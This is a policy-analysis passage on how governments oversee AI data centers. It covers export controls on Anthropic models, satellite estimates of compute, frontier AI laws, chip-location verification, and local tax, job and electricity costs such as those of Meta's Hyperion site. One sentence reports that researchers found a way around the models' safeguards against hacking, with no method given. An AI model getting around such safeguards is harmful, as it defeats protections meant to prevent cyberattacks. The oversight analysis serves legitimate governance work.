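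Host governments have come closest to gaining power over AI through data rules. China, Russia and Turkey require companies to store some kinds of data inside the country, which Heyes says forces cloud companies to build there if they want the business. But this power comes mainly from having customers, and Heyes warns that companies may avoid a small country that makes the same demand.

### A home government switches off a model

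The clearest case of a government controlling who could use a model did not involve hosting. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking.

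Anthropic couldn't quickly block only foreigners, so it turned the models off for everyone. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to remove access for "all users in all regions," according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Even a government with an Amazon data center on its territory would have lost access. On June 26 the department let some trusted partners use Mythos again, and by July 1 it had lifted the controls on both models.

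The order may not have been lawful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet wasn't an export. The firm also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Anthropic had already obeyed, so the order worked for about two weeks without a court deciding whether it was valid.

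A host government could order a data center on its territory to stop running a model, but the developer could keep running copies elsewhere. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe a more modest option, in which a data center checks that a customer's algorithms and data comply with the law before accepting the work. That could give some influence to countries that are neither home to a major developer nor an important market for one. A single host that required such checks might lose customers to other countries, so the idea would work better if many hosts adopted the same rules.

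## What host governments can see and inspect

Most of the host governments in these cases can find out how much pollution a data center may emit, but there is no sign that any of them can find out which models a company trains there. Facility oversight covers a site's use of air, water, land and electricity, while AI oversight covers who trains which model, whether the developer has tested it for dangerous abilities, and how well the developer protects its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. An air inspector can measure turbine exhaust without knowing anything about AI, and a safety evaluator can test a model without being on the same continent as the data center.

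| Host | What officials can check | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Exhaust, and the backup generators of large grid customers | Sites that stay off the grid don't file the grid disclosures |
| New Mexico | Exhaust, water and the use of state land | Developers redacted large parts of their first permit applications |
| West Virginia | Exhaust | Developers can keep much of their paperwork confidential, and local building inspectors can't enter certified sites |
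| Mississippi | Exhaust | The state exempted the temporary turbines from permits |
| Quebec | Effects on the grid, energy efficiency and reuse of heat | The criteria for awarding power don't mention AI safety |
| Norway | Who runs a site, its security and its emergency plans | These rules don't require tests of models |
| UAE | In principle, anything on site | The man who controls G42 is also the national security adviser |

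Norway's rules come closest to AI oversight because they deal with security. A thief who gets into a server hall may be able to copy a model's weights, so a host government that checks the guards and locks helps protect the model even if no official knows what it can do.

### Measuring a data center from outside

Epoch AI has no legal power to enter buildings, so its database is a good test of how much anyone can learn without that power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff find sites. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Staff look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

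The cooling equipment is the most informative because chips turn their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove. Epoch AI estimates the power of the computing hardware as

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. Epoch AI's model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from the fans. Converting the towers' water flow, given in a permit document, yields nearly the same figure. If the overhead is no more than 1.2, the computing hardware in that building can draw between 175 and 210 MW.

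The next step is to estimate the number of chips. Servers also contain ordinary processors and networking equipment, so Epoch AI often multiplies the power of each AI chip by 1.74. If each chip is rated at 1,000 watts, for example, 100 MW would supply about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI infers the type of chip from data on which companies bought which chips, assuming about three months between sale and installation.

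Product specifications suggest the cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. When Epoch AI compared its estimates with other evidence, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. But it had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so the comparison probably overstates the method's accuracy. The factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI gives for its power estimates is a safer guide. With that factor, an estimate of 100 MW means the true figure is likely between 71 and 140 MW, or 41,000 to 80,000 of those chips. About one estimate in five will be further off than that.

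Some mistakes are larger, as when Epoch AI misidentified the type of cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Permits and company statements help catch such errors. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

Other sites are hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centers, for example, have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. By comparing its database with the total computing power of the chips sold, Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. More than half of the world's AI compute could therefore be at sites it hasn't listed.

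The method also reveals little about what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates the site's power, chips and cost, and lists Google DeepMind as its user, but marks that identification as "speculative." Satellite images also could not help enforce the American rule on remote access by Chinese companies, because the rule's threshold of roughly 760 H100 chips is far smaller than the error in an estimate for any large site.

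A host government could copy this work cheaply, although the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies. A host can usually ask the operator how many chips it has, so satellite estimates are more useful to a foreign government, or to a host that wants to check the operator's answer.

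### What disappears when a site leaves the grid

A data center that never connects to the grid doesn't need a connection study and, in Texas, doesn't have to disclose its other requests for power. The utility has no record of how much electricity the site uses. The host government's energy planners may notice it only through its demand for gas.

A gas plant is hard to hide because it has rows of engines or turbines and gives off heat that a thermal camera can detect. Thomas used satellite images to check developers' claims. In May 2026, 18 of the 32 engines planned for the first phase of EdgeConneX's plant in New Albany, Ohio, were visible. At Project Frontier, a Stargate site in Texas with 2.58 GW of gas engines planned, five buildings were going up but no generators were visible.

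In the United States, a gas plant normally needs an air permit too. Grid-connected data centers usually have permits for their diesel backup generators, but those permits are becoming less useful for estimating a site's size because the largest sites often install much less backup capacity than they would need to meet peak demand. An application for a gas plant can list turbine models and capacities, and sometimes includes blueprints and the owner's name. So in a state with open records, a site with its own gas plant may be easier to study than one on the grid.

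This advantage depends on the permit process. Ohio's 45-day approval gives outsiders little time to read an application, and West Virginia's confidentiality rules can hide parts of an application. Mississippi exempted xAI's temporary turbines, so there was no application to read.

Outside the United States, permits are often not online, so Epoch AI can watch a building go up in Abu Dhabi but has much more trouble learning what the owner will build next. The UAE government presumably knows, so secrecy there mostly weakens oversight by others, including journalists, Emirati residents and foreign governments worried about who uses the chips.

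### AI laws that follow the developer

Moving a data center gets a company away from the old host's air rules and inspectors, but it does little to avoid the main AI safety laws. These usually apply because of who developed a model or where people can use it:

| Law | What it covers | What moving the servers changes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nothing in the definition |
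| New York's RAISE Act | Models above the same threshold that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York | It helps only if the company has no other link to New York |
| EU AI Act | Companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Nothing, if they still sell in the EU |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and prevent theft of unreleased models. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law blocks new city and county rules on how these developers manage catastrophic risk, so a California county can't add its own model safety test to a data center's building permit.

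The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) will take effect on January 1, 2027. An amendment signed in March brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But New York's law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to enforce it. Large developers must tell that office who owns them and where their New York offices are. The law doesn't specifically ask where their data centers are, though the office can require more information. Both states exempt incident reports from public records laws, so a town with a data center might never learn of an incident there.

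Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that such laws are converging on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

The European Union has stronger powers. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), since August 2 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, and order a company to reduce its risks. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In New York the maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, about what a 100 MW data center earns in a day at Thomas's rate. Developers also have to notify the European Commission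 when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. European officials can use most of these powers without visiting a data center.

Keeping a model private may let a developer avoid more of these rules than moving its servers would. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only there, New York's law wouldn't apply and the European law might not either. California would still expect the company to send regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using the model internally.

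The federal government relied mainly on voluntary promises in 2026. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the September accord between President Trump and AI companies included independent audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves." *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. These audits could reveal more about a model than any host's permit does, but the companies choose and pay the auditors.

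Congress may replace state AI laws with federal ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override them for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. If either passed, states would probably keep their authority over turbines but lose much of whatever authority they have over models.

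### Checks that need the host's help

A government can't tell from a site's size whether a developer has trained a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. One H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that capacity, reaching the threshold would take about 35 million chip-hours. Abilene could do this in about a day and a half, and a 100 MW site with similar chips could do it in 12 days. Officials need records of how the operator used its chips, because an inspector who visited once a month could easily miss the whole run.

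Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud companies and AI developers report large training runs, and they recommend leaving small users out. A cloud company already tracks its customers' chip-hours for billing, so it could flag anyone who rents tens of millions. Because a developer could split a run among several companies, governments would have to share these reports, which would contain trade secrets. An American rule for American operators could cover many foreign sites without the host governments' help. Richardson and colleagues found that in 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the data center investment they could link to an American or Chinese operator.

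Sastry and colleagues also suggest an international registry of AI chips, which would let a government check whether chips were still where their owner said they were. For example, a trusted server could send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 400 km away. A chip smuggled from Dubai to Shanghai would need at least 64 milliseconds to answer a server in Dubai. A smuggler can't make the reply arrive sooner without copying the secret key that identifies the chip onto another device. Like counting server racks, this test can detect smuggling but can't detect remote use of the chips.

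An international agreement could go further and let inspectors into data centers. Inspectors wouldn't have to count every chip. If 1% of the chips in a registry were missing, checking 300 randomly chosen entries would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Checking how people had used the chips would be harder, because inspectors would need the operator's logs and a way to confirm that nobody had altered them.

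| Proposal | What a small state agency would need | What a Gulf ministry would need |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from compute providers | A law requiring reports, secure storage, and a few people who understand computing records | The same, plus enough independence to question a company with powerful owners |
| Chip location checks | Very little, if chipmakers or the federal government run the checks | Trusted servers in the region and permission to share the results |
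| International inspection | Site plans and permit files for federal officials, who would negotiate access | A right of entry for foreigners and a way to keep military computers separate |

A state like West Virginia could therefore do most of its share of the work with a small staff if the federal government took the lead. The UAE would have to let foreigners check G42, a company that one of its leaders controls, which would probably be harder for it than providing money and staff. G42's offer to let American officials monitor its chips suggests the country's leaders might accept such checks if they got something in return.

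### Whether one big investor weakens regulators

Some of the cases support the claim that dependence on a large investor makes regulators lenient. Mississippi gave xAI's turbines an exemption that a federal judge later rejected, and its governor asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. West Virginia made one department responsible for both attracting and certifying data centers.

But regulators have also slowed very large projects. New Mexico's land commissioner refused Project Jupiter a pipeline route after the governor had supported the project. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has had trouble getting an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant, according to Thomas. Seven of the nine installments of computing capacity that Nebius owes Microsoft depend on that plant.

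The decisions in New Mexico suggest that an inspector's independence matters. The land commissioner was elected separately from the governor, and her office had little to lose if the developers left. An Emirati inspector examining G42 would not have that independence.

These cases can't settle the matter because developers may choose places where regulators were already lenient, in which case the leniency would explain the investment. A better test would compare how the same agency treats a huge data center and an ordinary factory with similar emissions.

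Funding can also affect a regulator's independence. New York will charge large AI developers for the cost of its new office. Because the fees are compulsory, a company can't cut off the money when it dislikes a decision, as it could if the office depended on donations or on revenue from that company's next data center.

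## Jobs, taxes and costs in host communities

A data center usually brings its host community a busy construction period, a small number of well-paid permanent jobs and a lot of taxable property. The permanent jobs are too few to change most counties much, so whether residents benefit overall depends mainly on how much tax the host has waived and who pays for the electricity supply.

### Virginia's experience

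Northern Virginia is the world's largest data center market. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors such as electricians and security guards. About 1,500 people work on the site at the height of construction, which takes only 12 to 18 months.

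According to the audit, the data center industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia, a figure that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, often cites. About 59,000 of those jobs come from construction, including jobs at suppliers and at businesses where construction workers spend their wages. Most of the jobs therefore depend on Virginia continuing to build data centers. The figure also comes from an input-output model, which estimates how many jobs an industry's spending supports but doesn't subtract the jobs those workers would otherwise have had.

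Local tax revenue is a better argument for data centers. They provided 31% of local tax revenue in Loudoun County and 7% in Prince William County in fiscal 2023. Both counties have cut their property tax rates on real estate, and Mecklenburg County has built schools. Data centers also cost local governments little, because they have few employees who need roads and school places. But the revenue depends on the tax rate. JLARC calculated that $150 million of computer equipment would bring one Virginia county $10.8 million over five years and another $0.4 million.

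The state government gets a worse deal than Loudoun does. Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, which saved companies $928.6 million in fiscal 2023, or about $116,000 for each of the industry's roughly 8,000 permanent jobs. Data centers have received more than half of the state's economic development incentives over the last decade, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025).

### How many jobs a data center adds

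A data center's effect on local jobs is harder to measure than the number of people it employs, because the effect depends on how many jobs the county would have had without it. Developers tend to choose counties that are already growing, so a simple comparison with other counties exaggerates the benefit.

*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment eventually rose by about 3.5% and wages by 5%. The employment gain was 4.1% in metropolitan counties and negligible in less populous ones. Rural sites often employ fewer than 100 people and bring in specialists from elsewhere, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, although rural unemployment fell slightly.

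In a county with 100,000 jobs, a 3.5% gain would be 3,500 jobs, far more than one data center employs. Suppliers and later data centers could account for some of those jobs, but some of the growth might have happened anyway.

Dany Bahar and Greg Wright tried to remove that growth by comparing places that got a data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. Both groups had presumably attracted developers. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports their results, based on about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects. A typical county gained only 100 to 200 jobs. Wages didn't change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5%. Even these estimates may be too high, since developers might cancel projects in places whose prospects have worsened.

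The estimates are also still changing. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), an earlier version of the same research, covered about half as many facilities and found that total private employment rose by 4 to 5%.

Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* found about 195 extra building-construction jobs for each data center in Texas, but no statistically clear gain in information jobs. New data center jobs seemed to replace other information jobs, such as those in telecommunications.

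To estimate the local effects of data centers, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, combined the industry's growth abroad with old features of a county that made it suitable for data centers, such as nearby long-distance fiber-optic cables. Neither should reflect the county's recent prospects. They found gains in employment and house prices between 1995 and 2020. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the gain in total employment was no longer statistically significant, but house prices still rose.

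On this evidence, a rural county should expect a few hundred permanent jobs at most from an ordinary data center. Most of the sites in these studies were much smaller than today's AI campuses, so a gigawatt site could have larger effects, especially while thousands of people are building it.

### Why a factory may do more

Governments often subsidize data centers as they do car plants. The best-known evidence for subsidizing large plants comes from Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti, who in 2010 compared counties that won a large factory with the runners-up. Five years after the opening, existing factories in the winning counties were 12% more productive than those in the losing counties. The gains were larger at factories with workers and technology similar to the new factory's.

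Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar found in 2020 that the average subsidy negotiated with a single company was $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $119,000 per job. Winning places gained jobs in the company's own industry, but Slattery and Zidar found no strong evidence of wider growth. Many of the subsidies may also have been unnecessary, since Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies these incentives, estimated in 2018 that they decide only 2 to 25% of companies' location choices.

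A plant helps other local businesses most when it buys from them or trains workers they can later hire. In Costa Rica, Alonso Alfaro-Ureña, Isabela Manelici and Jose Vasquez followed local firms that began supplying multinational companies. Four years later, those firms had 26% more workers and were 4 to 9% more productive.

A data center gives local firms fewer chances of this kind. JLARC found that equipment makes up 68% of data centers' capital investment in Virginia, and companies buy most of it outside the state. Construction, where local firms do much of the work, accounts for only 20%. Once the site opens, its main purchase is electricity. A car plant needs daily deliveries of seats and other parts, so suppliers have a reason to move nearby, but a chipmaker gains little from being near a data center that replaces its chips every few years.

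Communities can benefit more from a large cluster of data centers. Some makers of cooling and electrical equipment have moved to Virginia or expanded there, and an electricians' union in Northern Virginia increased its apprenticeship classes from 300 people to 500. Yue and Zeng found larger gains in counties that attracted several data centers within five years. But a rural county with one enormous campus has few similar businesses that could learn from it, and the electricians who work on the campus may have to leave when construction ends.

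### Electricity bills, water and air

In 2024 JLARC found that Virginia's data centers were paying their full share of the electricity system's current costs. But it expected their growth to raise everyone's bills, because utilities would have to build more power plants and lines while demand pushed up the price of power. By 2040 a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month, not counting inflation.

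In the region served by PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and 12 other states, the cost of securing enough power supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year. Brookings attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centers. That share comes to more than $100 for each of the region's 65 million people, although businesses pay part of it.

The local effect on electricity prices is harder to measure. Yue and Zeng found that prices rose by about 5% in places where they could isolate the effect of a data center. Alvarez and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared counties in the same state, but that comparison could miss a cost that a utility spreads over all its customers. The group later revised its method and found price increases that take years to appear.

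Water use depends mostly on the cooling system. Most Virginia data centers use no more water than a large office building, though a few use much more. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) models a cluster of 1,024 chips in the UAE. The cluster would use 34.3 million liters of water a year with evaporative cooling, but only 0.57 million with immersion cooling, in which the chips sit in a liquid that carries away their heat. The difference matters in Abu Dhabi because much of the UAE's drinking water comes from desalination, which takes a lot of energy.

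JLARC found that diesel generators at data centers that rely on the grid run mainly for tests and produce less than 4% of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxides. That figure is little help in judging air pollution in a place like Southaven, where gas turbines supply everyday power.

### The case for Meta's Hyperion

Meta is building its largest data center, Hyperion, in Richland Parish, a poor farming area of about 20,000 people in northeast Louisiana. The company announced it as a $10 billion project in 2024 and raised the figure to more than $50 billion in July 2026. Meta plans 5 GW of computing capacity there and expects to finish around 2036.

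Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* predicts 7,500 construction jobs at the peak, 1,000 permanent jobs and 1,900 jobs in other businesses. Meta has signed contracts worth $1.6 billion with Louisiana companies. In *Meta’s AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion* (Lake, 2026), the owner of a local bus company says it has grown from 40 coaches to 102 and that most of its drivers at the site now earn more than $80,000, nearly twice the region's median income. Meta has also pledged $1 billion for roads, water and sewers, according to WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026).

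The schools have gained too. Louisiana exempts Meta's equipment from most sales tax for 20 years, but Lake reports that the company still pays a 1% local tax on its purchases. The parish spends this money on bonuses for school employees, and some teachers have received about $50,000, close to a year's salary.

State officials argue that without the exemption they would have had no data center to tax. Susan Bourgeois, the state's economic development secretary, recalled Meta's position as "If you don't have this, we will not consider your state." *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025) similarly reports that Meta's representatives called the project a non-starter without the exemption at an early meeting. Texas, Mississippi and several other states already had similar exemptions. Even a fifth of the normal property tax on a $50 billion campus could easily exceed the full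 tax on the farmland it replaced.

This is a good argument for Louisiana, if Meta meant what it said, but a much weaker one for the states as a group. If they all withdrew their exemptions together, Meta would still have to put its data centers somewhere, and Brookings found that the biggest operators cared more about power, land and fiber-optic connections than about tax breaks.

Many residents have gained less than the teachers and bus drivers. Lake describes rising rents and attempted evictions as construction workers moved in, and WRKF reports that crashes on roads near the site rose by more than 600%. Dozens of officials signed nondisclosure agreements covering large development projects, including the original Meta deal, so residents learned little about the Meta deal's terms while they could still influence them.

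### Forgone tax per permanent job

Neither the state nor the parish has estimated how much tax it is giving up, but the lost sales tax on chips can be roughly calculated. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Sherwood News that Meta would spend about $35 billion on chips, in an area where the combined sales tax is 9.56%. Meta still pays 1%, so the lost sales tax would be 8.56% of that spending, or about $3 billion.

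| Assumption | Forgone sales tax | Permanent jobs | Forgone tax per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta buys $35 billion of chips once | $3 billion | 1,000 | $3 million |
| Same purchase, with the state's estimate of indirect jobs | $3 billion | 2,900 | $1 million |
| Same purchase, with half the promised jobs | $3 billion | 500 | $6 million |
| Meta buys the same value of chips four times in 20 years | $12 billion | 1,000 | $12 million |

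Spread over 20 years, $3 million per job is $150,000 a year, more than the roughly $100,000 that the average data center worker in Virginia earns. The $3 million is also about 25 times the average subsidy per job that Slattery and Zidar found.

The estimate could be too low. The $35 billion figure predates the July expansion, and the calculation leaves out other equipment, construction materials and the parish's 80% discount on property tax. On the other hand, Louisiana has lost nothing if Meta would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Even with a 25% chance of that, the top of Bartik's range, the expected loss is $2.25 million per job. Tax per job also isn't the only sensible test, because a parish might accept a data center mainly for its tax payments, though in that case it makes little sense to waive most of them.

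### Who pays for Hyperion's power plants

Entergy, the local utility, plans to build ten gas plants with a combined capacity of 7.5 GW for Hyperion. They would increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2025, state regulators approved the first three plants, at a cost of $3.2 billion (S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025)). The other seven are part of a $21.37 billion request that also includes power lines and batteries.

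Entergy says that Meta will pay the full cost of its service and that the two agreements will save other customers $2.65 billion over 20 years. A utility has many costs that don't rise with each new customer, such as repairing lines after storms, so if Meta pays part of those, everyone else can pay less. The savings would be about $10 a month for each of Entergy Louisiana's 1.1 million customers if divided equally.

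The main risk comes after Meta's contracts end. Meta will cover the cost of the first three plants for 15 years, according to The Lens, but Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* says the plants should last 30. If Entergy recovers their cost evenly over those 30 years, $1.6 billion will remain unpaid when Meta's obligation ends. The agreement for the rest runs for 20 years. If everything it covers also lasts 30 years, a third of the cost, or $7.1 billion, would remain unpaid.

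If Meta then left, other customers could in the worst case owe $8.7 billion, or about $7,900 each. But Entergy could use the plants to replace older ones or sell their power to new customers, and Meta might renew. Still, the promised savings would cover less than a third of the unpaid balance.

Earthjustice, which represents consumer groups, fears Meta could leave much sooner. Meta has transferred 80% of the data center's ownership to a venture with the investment firm Blue Owl and now leases the site for four years at a time. Ending the lease wouldn't necessarily end the power contract, but customers need to know which company would then owe the money and whether it could pay. In February 2026 the Louisiana Public Service Commission, which regulates Entergy, declined to investigate.

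In August the commission turned down another chance to learn more about Hyperion's jobs and power demand, voting 3 to 1 against letting opponents subpoena the information (McEwen (2026), in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key*). Hawkins (2026) reported in November, in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval for seven*, that one of the plants already under construction was over budget. The commission plans to vote on the next seven plants on December 16. Opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote, saying the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas*).

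### How hosts can keep more of the value

The way a host gets paid makes an enormous difference. These figures put the earlier examples on a common scale of 100 MW, although they measure different kinds of income:

| Host | Source of income | Amount per year for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Doña Ana County | Negotiated payments from Project Jupiter | About $0.4 million |
| A gas state and its landowners | Taxes and royalties on gas | $6.6 million |
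| Quebec | Proposed increase in the price of power | $41 million |
| Abu Dhabi | Renting out chips, if G42 owns them | Up to $1.1 billion, before costs |

Abu Dhabi could earn the most, but could also lose billions if demand fell, because a company backed by its government would have bought the chips. A county can't take that risk, but it can negotiate better terms.

Revenue sharing, as in West Virginia's property tax formula, spreads the gains beyond the host county. It can also leave the people beside the site with too little, so a fair formula would give the nearest communities a larger share. A payment set as a percentage of assessed value has an advantage over a fixed payment like Doña Ana's because it rises if the developer expands.

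A savings fund suits revenue that comes in bursts. Loudoun and Prince William have used data center taxes to build reserves. If Meta paid Richland's 1% tax on $35 billion of chips, the parish would receive $350 million. The parish could invest all of it and spend 4% a year, giving its schools $14 million a year for decades instead of large bonuses that may stop when construction ends.

Minimum payments protect other customers if a data center uses less power than it reserved. Since 2025, AEP Ohio, the utility that serves New Albany, has required new large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years. Virginia regulators approved similar terms for Dominion, which take effect in 2027 and require 14-year contracts. Those contracts are still much shorter than the life of a gas plant. Louisiana could address this by requiring Meta to pay the plants' remaining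 cost if it leaves.

Louisiana has tried two ways of paying for new power lines at the same site. Under the first agreement, all of Entergy's customers share more than half a billion dollars in transmission costs, according to Earthjustice. Under the second, Entergy says Meta will pay for 240 miles of new lines. The second agreement is better for households if Meta keeps paying until the debt on the lines is paid off.

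A host community could also ask for computing time. Finland hosts LUMI, a publicly funded supercomputer, and the countries that helped pay for it receive shares of its time. None of the American host communities described here has a similar right at a private AI campus. One percent of the computing time at a 100 MW site would be worth about $11 million a year at Thomas's rate, more than the gas taxes and royalties in the table. A rural parish would need a university partner, or permission to resell the time, to benefit much from it.

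In the Carnegie model, a six-month delay costs a site slightly more than losing state tax incentives, so developers would accept some of these terms if the host could reduce delays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public money subsidizing such a profitable industry.

### Opposition and moratoria in 2026

Seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data center in their area, according to a March 2026 Gallup poll that Lake cites. Fewer oppose living near a nuclear plant. Brookings reports that more than 100 communities have adopted temporary bans, and state legislators filed over 300 bills about data centers in the first six weeks of the year.

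New York went furthest when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on new discretionary environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more while the state writes standards for them. Maine's legislature had already passed a moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a $550 million plan to turn a closed mill into a data center. She did sign a law that bars data centers from receiving state tax incentives.

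Semafor's *Data center demand drives gas development surge* (2026) reported in August that Texas had passed a moratorium too. It is doubtful that this was a state law, since the legislature had no regular session in 2026 and developers were still planning more gas power in Texas than anywhere else.

A pause like New York's could plausibly push projects toward gas states, because a year's delay costs developers so much. Training sites are the most likely to move, since they don't need to be near customers. But no study has shown that this is happening, and many developers had already chosen Texas before New York acted. Researchers could test this by tracking how many of the companies waiting to build in New York withdrew and applied elsewhere.

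People in gas states also object to data centers, including in Hood County, Tucker County and Richland Parish. They often have less power to stop them, because Texas counties usually can't zone and West Virginia has overridden local rules. Moratoria elsewhere may therefore lead developers to build where residents have less say, even if those residents dislike the projects just as much.
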